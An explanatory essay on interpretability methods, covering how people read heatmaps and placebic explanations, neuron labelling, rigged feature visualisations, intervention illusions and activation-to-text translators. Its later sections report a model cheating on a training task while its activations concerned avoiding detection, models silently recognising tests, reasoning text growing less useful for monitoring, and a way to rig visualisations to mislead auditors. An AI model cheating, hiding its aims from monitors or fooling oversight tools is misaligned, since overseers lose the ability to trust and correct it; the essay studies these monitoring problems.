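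CLIP can also miss distinctions that matter. When Colin and colleagues compared descriptions with whole photographs, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" got the same score, 0.312. The more specific description scored higher, 0.29 against 0.261, only when they cropped the photographs to the most active area.

The clicking test is better evidence of understanding, since people have to predict something about a photograph they haven't seen. Its weakness is that the right answer comes from a heatmap, and the scores depend on the heatmap method. When the researchers rescored the clicks with a different method, every model's score fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B stayed first and DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed last, but ViT-S dropped from second to fourth.

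### Comparing a heatmap with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, tried to explain how people get from a heatmap to a belief about a network. In their theory, people first assume that the network will classify a picture as they would themselves. They then compare the heatmap with the ones they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and shift towards the answer that matches best. In symbols,

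P(c | e) ∝ P(c) × exp[−λ(1 − sim(e, e_c))],

where c is a possible answer, P(c) is how likely the person thought it was before seeing the heatmap e, and e_c is the heatmap they would have drawn for it. The similarity, sim, is 1 for a perfect match, and λ determines how much a mismatch counts.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the network labelled a picture "toaster" and a 30% chance that it labelled it "quill". They are then shown a heatmap that has a similarity of 0.3 to the one they would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to the one they would draw for a quill. If λ is 5, seeing the heatmap multiplies their odds of "quill" by e^2.5, or about 12, so they are now 84% sure that the label was "quill".

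Yang and colleagues tested this with 89 photographs, of which ResNet-50 had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants had to say whether the network had chosen the right label or a particular wrong one. One group of 41 saw only the photographs, and another of 46 also saw heatmaps. To get the heatmaps that people would have drawn, the researchers had other participants outline the regions they considered important for each label.

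Without heatmaps, people predicted that the network would be right 73% of the time, but it had been right about only 34% of these photographs. Heatmaps improved people's predictions by 14 percentage points where the network was wrong and made them about 3 points worse where it was right. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people did worse with a heatmap than without one.

The benefit therefore depends on how often the network makes mistakes. If the same effects held for a network that is right 90% of the time, heatmaps would make people's predictions worse by about one point on average.

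The theory's predictions correlated at .86 with people's answers across the photographs. Some of that correlation must come from the starting beliefs, which the researchers measured directly and put into the formula. But the full theory predicted the answers significantly better than the starting beliefs alone did, so the comparison with people's own drawings seems to matter.

If the theory is right, projection is part of how people normally read a heatmap. This can help them, because a heatmap that looks nothing like what they would have drawn for "toaster" is a good hint that the network predicted something else. But people make the same comparison when the heatmap has little to do with the network. Guided Backpropagation outlines the bird even when the network's weights are random. A reader would have outlined the bird too, so the heatmap would make them more confident that the network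 had recognised it.

The comparison also fails if the network relies on something the reader wouldn't have drawn for any of the answers. The heatmap then matches each answer about equally badly, so the reader has no reason to change their mind.

### Explanations without content

People may respond to an explanation just because it has the form of one. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask people at a library's copying machine to let the researcher go first. When the researcher had only a few copies to make, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher said they were in a rush. When the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why they should go first, 93% agreed.

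Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones. For example, the empty explanation for requesting personal details was "because they are necessary for the algorithm", while the real one was that the algorithm would use them to calculate calorie and nutrient needs.

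These are the numbers of people in each group who agreed or strongly agreed with two of the statements on a questionnaire, and who chose the salad that the app recommended for lunch:

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
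| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

People given empty explanations felt they had understood the algorithm about as often as people given real ones, though only people given real explanations strongly agreed that they had. Each group had ten people, so the similarity is only suggestive, as Eiband and colleagues say.

The choice of the salad is weaker evidence than it seems, because the supposedly empty explanation included a promise that following the recommendation would give the best result. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to this promise rather than to the meaningless reason that came with it. A better comparison would give every group the same promise and vary only the reason.

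Empty or misleading explanations don't always persuade people to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest had won or lost, and gave some of them an AI's prediction with a bogus explanation, one that was plausible but unfaithful. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. People could probably judge the songs for themselves, whereas few can check a calorie calculation in their head.

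Eiband and colleagues suggest that future studies compare real explanations with empty ones, not only with no explanation. This is good advice for the same reason that drug trials use placebos. If an empty explanation produces as much trust as a real one, the trust doesn't come from the real one's content.

### Numbers that people couldn't interpret

*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes a case in which an honest explanation misled people. Participants watched videos of three robots that crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots moved identically and differed only in how they "thought out loud". One gave reasons in ordinary English, one announced each move, and one displayed a list of numbers.

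The numbers were Q-values, which estimate how good each possible action would be. The robots always took the action with the highest Q-value, so anyone who knew which number belonged to which action could have predicted every move. But the researchers didn't tell participants what the numbers meant or which actions they belonged to.

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results for 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no AI background. The students rated the robot with numbers as less understandable but more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. One student thought maths had "an aura of intelligence". Others couldn't make sense of the numbers but expected to be able to act on them later.

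People without an AI background didn't rate the robot with numbers as more intelligent overall, but some inferred that it must be intelligent because they couldn't understand it. Both these readers and the students found symbols impressive even without a definite meaning.

On every measure, the students preferred the robot that gave reasons in English. A language model had produced those reasons to sound like what a person might say while doing the task. The robot's choices came from the Q-values, so the explanation the students liked best was a plausible story about its behaviour. The Q-values were unreadable without labels, and correct labels would have helped a great deal.

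### Feeling helped and being helped

People often use language models to explain unreadable machine explanations. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people heatmaps, charts and similar explanations, with and without text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26. People with the least experience of such explanations gained most. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone understood the systems better, so the text may only have made people feel better informed.

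Studies that measure both how well people understand an explanation and how well they think they understand it often find a gap. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) measured both. With Shapley explanations, which divide the credit for a decision among the factors that went into it, people wrongly thought they knew how to change a factor to get the outcome they wanted. They were wrong because such an explanation can show that income counted heavily against a loan, for instance, but not how much income would be enough.

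How meaningful an explanation looks can also affect what people think of the system. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. They took the lack of a familiar meaning as a sign that the system worked badly, which is a mistake in the opposite direction from pareidolia.

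Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them difficult science and maths problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out reasoning text. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups. Their published figures imply the following acceptance rates:

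| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Judged correctly (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61 | 53 | 54 |
| The model's reasoning text | 76 | 55 | 60 |
| A summary of that text | 65 | 52 | 56 |
| An argument for the answer | 75 | 58 | 58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 60 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. This seems too harsh a judgment of the reasoning text. It made people 15 points more likely to accept a right answer and only 2 points more likely to accept a wrong one, so it seems to have helped them tell the two apart. The arguments for and against did equally well overall, but they also made people less likely to accept wrong answers. That would be more useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

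Each acceptance rate is based on about a hundred judgements, so differences of five or six points could easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that none of these explanations helped much, because even in the best groups people misjudged two answers in five.

People also rated reasoning text and its summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, but those who read the full reasoning text judged answers as accurately as anyone. Here too, people's ratings of how helpful an explanation was poorly predicted how well they could use it.

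### Symbols that steer models but mislead people

In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) found symbols that have a definite effect on a model but that people misread, which is something like the reverse of pareidolia.

They asked three models that accept images, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to solve a simple programming problem. It has two equally good kinds of solution, a recursive one, in which a function calls itself, and an iterative one, which uses a loop. With the problem came a picture of a coloured shape and an instruction to look at it. The researchers measured each picture's effect as

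ΔP = P(recursion | picture) − P(recursion | no picture),

using 20 solutions for each picture.

Claude and GPT-5.4 always wrote loops when given no picture and always used recursion when shown a red heart. Photographs and random noise had no such effect, and describing the shape in words mostly didn't either. Each model responded to its own set of shapes. Claude switched to recursion for hearts, triangles and circles of almost any colour, but not for branching arrows, which would look much more like recursion to a programmer.

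Tartaglini and colleagues then asked seven people whether the most effective symbols stood for recursion or iteration. Only about 36% of their answers matched the direction the symbol pushed the model, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, people mostly associated hearts with iteration. With so few people, it isn't clear that they did worse than chance, and the researchers call this part exploratory, but it gives no sign that people could read these symbols.

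The models did not interpret the symbols well either. When the researchers asked them directly what each symbol meant, their answers correlated only weakly with its effect on them (.22 to .31). In another experiment, a model had to choose symbols that would make a second copy of itself use recursion. Claude tended to send spirals, infinity signs and arrows. About 67% of the time, people understood the symbols that models sent, but these were generally not the symbols with the strongest effects.

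The sender could see how the other copy responded and try again. This usually led to a symbol that worked, but people found the successful symbols harder to read than the failed first attempts, and their accuracy fell from 66.7% to 44.4%. The same happened when models combined shapes to convey abstract concepts or short stories. It didn't happen when the models could draw freely, and people identified every story from those drawings.

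## Tests that use a label to predict or change what the model does

A label implies predictions about the model, which researchers can test without asking whether anyone finds the label meaningful. If the label "legal text" is correct, the feature should be active on new contracts and inactive on recipes. Changing the feature should also affect the model's behavior on contracts more than on recipes.

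### Precision and recall

Suppose someone runs a language model on 100,000 passages, 2,000 of which are legal text, and looks at the 20 passages on which one feature is most active. Nineteen of them are legal, so they label the feature "legal text". But the feature is active on 1,000 passages in total, and only 300 of those are legal:

| | Legal | Not legal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature active | 300 | 700 |
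| Feature inactive | 1,700 | 97,300 |

Precision is the share of the passages activating the feature that fit the label. Recall is the share of the passages fitting the label that activate the feature. Here,

precision = 300 / 1,000 = 30%

recall = 300 / 2,000 = 15%.

Someone who used the label to predict that the feature would be active on a new legal passage would be wrong 85% of the time.

The label is only partly projection, though. Only 2% of all the passages are legal, so a passage that activates the feature is 15 times as likely to be legal as a random one. Perhaps the feature responds to numbered clauses, which are common in contracts but also appear in building standards, and which many legal texts lack. That would explain both the low precision and the low recall. If so, the feature should also be active on the numbered rules of a board game, which the label "legal text" doesn't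 predict.

Precision can also depend on how active the feature is. If 101 of the next 180 passages are legal, and 180 of the remaining 800, precision falls from 95% in the top 20 to 56% in the next 180 and 22.5% in the rest. The label might then describe strong activity reasonably well but weak activity badly.

This makes it easy to get a misleadingly high score. For example, a language model that recognises legal text perfectly might have to say which of 100 passages activate the feature, when half of them do. It will classify about 64% of them correctly if researchers draw the active half at random from the 1,000 passages, and about 97% if they draw it from passages like the top 20.

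### The choice of texts

The choice of text collection also matters. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a neuron in BERT that seemed to mean different things depending on which collection its most activating sentences came from. The "legal text" feature could easily behave the same way if it really responds to numbered clauses. It would look like a contract feature in a law firm's archive and a board-game feature in a collection of game rules, and neither collection alone would reveal the mistake.

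Some researchers are now much more optimistic about naming neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in GoogLeNet's last layer had seemed interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret. However, a neuron that is easy to interpret may not behave as its name suggests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) describes a more relevant Goodfire result, that automated explanations of neurons can predict their behaviour. How much this helps with unexpected behaviour depends on whether the predictions still hold for unusual prompts, where people most need them.

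Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, proposes that researchers state exactly which population of texts a reading describes. Wilam tried this on OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that writes code, with constructs from the programming language Python. For the "for" loop, the method goes roughly like this:

1. Generate programs that contain a real loop (set A). Draw everything else, such as variable names, length and nearby code, at the rates found in a large collection of Python files.
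2. Generate similar programs in which the word "for" has some other role, such as being part of a comment (set B).
3. Generate ordinary code without regard to loops (set C), and measure each neuron's usual activity μ₀ and its usual spread σ₀.
4. Rescale every activation x as z = (x − μ₀)/σ₀.
5. Subtract the average z on set B from the average z on set A.

A neuron that scores 2 responds more strongly to the loop than to the bare word, by twice its usual spread. The scores of all the neurons make up the loop's profile.

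Wilam then generates a second batch of programs to find out how much the profile changes by chance. The distance between two profiles is

d = √(2(1 − cos)),

where cos is their cosine similarity. If the two batches have a similarity of 0.98, the distance between them is 0.2, and this becomes the unit of noise. If the profile from a later stage of training has a similarity of 0.92 with the earlier one, the distance is 0.4, or two units.

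Nine checks accompany each set of readings. In one, the researcher shuffles the labels of sets A and B, and in another, the researcher compares two halves of the same set. The real profile is worth interpreting only if it differs clearly from the results of these checks.

Another check supports the warning drawn from BERT. Changing the mix of code around a construct, such as using more of some kinds of names or nesting, typically moved a profile by 2.34 units of noise, even though the construct stayed the same. The neurons that seem to respond to a construct therefore depend partly on the code around it.

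Python suits this method because its grammar defines what counts as a loop, whereas people can disagree about what counts as legal text. The method starts from a concept and looks for matching neurons, which is closer to testing recall than precision, so a high score doesn't show that a neuron responds only to loops.

### Pictures that can be made to show anything

Synthetic images optimised to activate a feature differ from ordinary data even more than an unusual text collection does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can modify it to make these images show whatever they like, while barely changing how it processes photographs.

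They did this in GoogLeNet with a small circuit. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D responds to donuts. The researchers added a classifier, E, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and wired up three more units:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C,

where k is a very large number. When the input is a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A responds to feathers. When someone searches for the image that activates A most, E is 0 throughout the search, so C is zero and the search ends with a picture of a donut. A person who saw only that picture would name the unit "donut", although it ignores donuts in every photograph.

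Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to give every unit in the last layer the wrong picture, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make units show the Mona Lisa. In another network, ResNet-50, they used a different method to give all 512 units in a layer nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy. A company could in principle use such methods to hide something from a regulator who relied on these pictures.

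Most networks don't contain a trap like this, so the researchers also tested an ordinary GoogLeNet. They reasoned that if a synthetic image of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They scored this similarity on a scale where 1 is typical of two photographs from the same class and 0 is typical of two from different classes. Synthetic images scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

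Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these synthetic images do not explain how networks process photographs. This goes a bit too far, because synthetic images helped people pick the right photograph in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues. But the check does show that a synthetic image can activate the right unit by a largely different route through the network than photographs do.

They also prove that no improvement in the search can guarantee a reliable picture. Suppose two units both reach their maximum of 1 on one image and their minimum of 0 on another. On all other images, one unit has an activity of 0.1 and the other has an activity of 0.9. Their pictures are identical, so nobody can use them to predict how either unit will respond to a new photograph. The proof covers neural networks in general, and it holds even for predicting only whether a unit's activity will be closer to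 its maximum or its minimum.

This result concerns what can be guaranteed and doesn't imply that real units behave this way. Geirhos and colleagues sensibly recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

### Changing a feature

Predicting when a feature will be active tests how its label fits the input. To test whether the label fits the mechanism, researchers have to change the feature. They have three main ways to do this:

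- Ablation removes the feature, for instance by setting its activity to zero.
- Steering adds some amount α of the feature's direction d to the model's internal activity h, so that h becomes h + αd.
- Patching runs the model on two inputs and copies part of the activity from one run into the other.

If the label "legal text" is right, ablating the feature should make the model worse at continuing contracts but not recipes. Steering with the feature should make the model's writing more like a contract.

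A successful intervention is stronger evidence than a description that fits, since many descriptions can fit the same contracts. An intervention changes only the feature and keeps the input the same, so if the output changes, the feature must affect it.

But this doesn't show that the label is right. Turning up a feature for numbered clauses might also make the model write contracts. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers first state what operation they think a part performs, then derive what an intervention should change and what it should leave the same. A useful test here would give different results depending on which of the two labels is right. If the feature represents numbered clauses, ablating it should worsen the model's performance on board-game rules but not on a contract written in continuous prose.

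A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because other parts of a network can compensate. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice that had to wait before making a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced a planning region on one side of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Each side could keep the plan and restore it in the other. Someone who had silenced only one side might have concluded that it didn't matter. Language models can also partly compensate for an ablation, to a degree that varies between inputs.

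Hu and colleagues turn these lessons into a logic of inference for claims about mechanisms. Researchers should ask five separate questions:

1. Is a feature, a neuron or something larger the right thing to study?
2. Does the model use the information it represents?
3. What role does each part play?
4. How do the parts depend on each other?
5. What stays the same under other conditions, such as a new training run?

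All the answers also depend on how the researchers measured. A label usually comes from work on the first question, but people easily read it as an answer to the third. The last question raises a problem for labels because sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model may find different features, even when those features together span much the same space. A label could then be correct for a feature in one autoencoder that another doesn't contain.

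### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Some interventions change the output as predicted even though the model never uses the supposed feature. Makelov and colleagues described such an illusion in patching in 2023. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the illusion combines two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and the other affects the output but is normally inactive.

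A small example shows how this works. Suppose a model's activity has two coordinates, u and v. On sentences about dogs u is −1, and on sentences about cats it is +1, but no later part of the model responds to u. The other coordinate, v, is 0 on all ordinary sentences, but if it were 1, the model would write about cats. Now someone patches the diagonal direction u + v from a cat sentence into a dog sentence:

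1. In the dog sentence, u = −1 and v = 0, so u + v = −1 and v − u = 1.
2. In the cat sentence, u = 1 and v = 0, so u + v = 1.
3. The patch changes u + v in the dog sentence to 1 and leaves v − u at 1.
4. The only values that satisfy both are u = 0 and v = 1.

The patch created activity in v, which was 0 in both sentences. Because the model now writes about cats, the diagonal still looks like its "cat" feature.

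Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Wu and colleagues replied that a real feature can lie partly in directions that don't affect later parts of the model, so an intervention that uses such a direction isn't necessarily misleading.

Sutter and colleagues argue that the problem is wider. They describe a "parasite feature", in which one direction detects a concept and another changes the output. The model may normally use both directions, but for unrelated purposes. An intervention then links them in a way the model doesn't.

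They demonstrated this with a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "the man next to the counter" would continue with "is", and "the woman next to the counter" with "are". They used a method that searches for a direction along which patches produce the results a given rule predicts, and it found one in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Patching along this direction from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man made plural verbs more likely, as if the model had a feature that used gender to choose the verb.

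The model has a direction that separates men from women and another that controls whether a verb is plural. The search found a way to turn a difference along the first into a movement along the second. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can always do this if the first direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and the second reliably controls the output, even when the two directions are at right angles.

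Nobody would propose that a model uses this rule, so the example is harmless. The second example is more worrying because it involves a plausible feature. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens, and researchers had proposed that language models do something similar. In Llama 3.1 8B, the search found a direction that seemed to represent the carried one. Patching along this direction from 18 + 11, which has no carry, was meant to change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Such patches often worked.

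But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the search had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The researchers acknowledge that other parts of the model could have compensated, but the drop is much smaller than one would expect if the model depended on these dimensions to carry digits.

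To show the difference between genuine and parasite features, they also moved the model's activity to points across the plane of these two dimensions and recorded how the output changed. For a genuine feature, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region where the model produces plural verbs. For the parasite features, the original inputs all lay in a region where the output didn't change. The inputs differed along one diagonal of the plane, while the output changed along the other.

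How much to worry about this depends on how researchers found the feature. These searches adjust the directions until the patches work, so it isn't very surprising that they do. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, hadn't selected the bird feature for its ability to whiten tails before they turned it up. But Sutter and colleagues speculate that a sparse autoencoder could merge two unrelated directions into one feature, so its features may not be entirely safe from this problem either.

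A good precaution would be to run the same search on a nonsensical rule, much as researchers run a labelling method on a random network. If the search works about as well on the nonsensical rule, its success on the sensible one is weak evidence that the model follows that rule.

### Checking the name apart from the function

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, build a related precaution into a language model by attaching small modules to several of its layers. Each module reduces its layer's activity to a few numbers, called concepts, and the model's prediction, such as whether a comment is toxic, has to come from these numbers. The researchers don't specify what the concepts should mean. After training, they collect the phrases and examples that activate each concept, and a language model proposes a name for it.

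Ranjbar and colleagues test a concept's name separately from its function. They test the name by checking whether the phrases and examples support it. They test the function by removing the concepts that contributed most to a prediction and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number of random ones. If the targeted removal changes the prediction much more, the model was relying on those concepts, whether or not their names are accurate.

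The method was nearly as accurate as an ordinary model at detecting toxic comments, but worse at recognising emotions, especially rare ones.

Separating the audits is a clear improvement, because a convincing name can no longer make up for a concept that has no effect on predictions. But a concept can pass both audits and still have a misleading name. Suppose a concept is named "insults" because most of the phrases that activate it are insults, and removing it changes many predictions. The model might still be relying mainly on the few phrases that mention a religion or nationality. To find out, researchers would have to check whether removing the concept affects comments with insults more than polite comments that mention a nationality.

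EleutherAI, a research group, describes a test that combines the two questions. A language model reads a text along with the labels of a sparse autoencoder's features and predicts how active each feature should be. The researchers then replace the real activities in the original model with these predictions. If the labels contained everything that mattered about the features, the model would behave almost as before.

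The "legal text" feature would do badly on this test. A reader who had only the label and applied it perfectly would turn the feature on for all 2,000 legal passages and no others. The feature would be wrongly on for 1,700 passages and wrongly off for 700. Whether these 2,400 errors mattered would depend on what the model uses the feature for, which a test of the label should reveal. Autoencoders don't reproduce a model's activity perfectly, so the fair comparison is with a model that runs on the autoencoder's real activities.

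### Translating internal activity into text

Newer tools use a language model to translate a model's internal activity at a given moment into whole sentences, rather than labelling features one at a time. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read their reasoning text may miss more. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already uses translation tools in some of its monitoring, but Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be the main safeguard.

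Such a tool produces fluent text whether or not it has read the activity correctly. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier tools. Patchscopes inserts the activity for a single word into a prompt for the translating model, while LIT trains the translating model to answer questions about the activity for a whole text. A typical question was what currency a country uses, where the activity came from a text that named the country. As a control, the researchers gave the translating model the text itself and no activity. These are the average shares of correct answers:

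| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only, no activity | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, the control did at least as well as either tool, so success on these questions doesn't show that a tool revealed anything people couldn't already read in the text.

LIT never sees the text, so it must still get the name of the country from the activity. Li and colleagues confirmed that the activity contains enough information for this by training another model to reconstruct the text from it. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as LIT's in most categories. A tool could therefore work out the text from the activity, then answer from its own knowledge.

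To separate what the two models had learned, they also tested cases where only the translating model had learned a fact. The translating model tended to fill in the answer from its own training. For example, suppose only the translating model has learned that Alice is from Peru. When asked what the other model's activity represents about Alice, it may answer "Peru", which is true but isn't something the other model has learned.

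Anthropic's natural language autoencoders have a built-in test of how much the text says about the activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One turns the activity h into a text z, and the other has to reconstruct h from z alone. Training reduces the average squared error,

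E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ],

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The finished systems reproduce 60 to 80% of the variation in the activity, so the text must contain a lot of information about it.

The information need not be in the ordinary meaning of the words, though. The two models could swap "cat" and "dog" without worsening the reconstruction, just as the self-driving car could swap red lights and pedestrians and still stop correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the error measure does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activity.

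They keep it readable by first training both models on summaries of the original texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, and by penalising the first model for changing too much in later training. The translations still have the short paragraphs and bold headings of Claude's summaries, so some of what makes them read like sensible explanations comes from those summaries.

The translations also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a translation might include a false claim that the text mentions a particular king. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur in the translations for several neighbouring words are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for themes and repetition. This is reasonable, but the same translator produces all the translations and could repeat a mistake, so repetition is not independent confirmation.

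Interventions provide a better test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme, ending in "grab it". The translation of the model's activity at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, though the model had not yet written the second line. The researchers edited the translation to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activity, and steered the model with the difference. When they steered strongly enough, the model stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house".

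This is good evidence that the translation captured something the model used to plan its rhyme, though the steering worked only about half the time. A useful control would be to edit one of the translation's false details the same way. If that changed the model's output as often, a successful edit would not show that the original words accurately described the model.

Sometimes researchers can check a translation against a record outside the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, and the translations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to find faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages. The faulty data would explain the behaviour well even if the translations had been wrong about the details.

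No such record exists when a translation is about something the model has concealed. Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, translations of its activity were about avoiding detection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also searched translations for signs that a model took a conversation for a test without saying so. They acknowledge that they cannot check these readings directly, so they tested whether the readings varied as expected. Translations mentioned tests more often when the model was being tested than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the test prompts more realistic.

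These results are encouraging, but the translator could also have produced them by recovering the prompt from the model's activity and then classifying that prompt as a test. To check for this, researchers could give the prompts directly to a copy of the translator and ask whether they look like tests. If its answers matched the translations, the translations would not show that the model had represented the conversations as tests.
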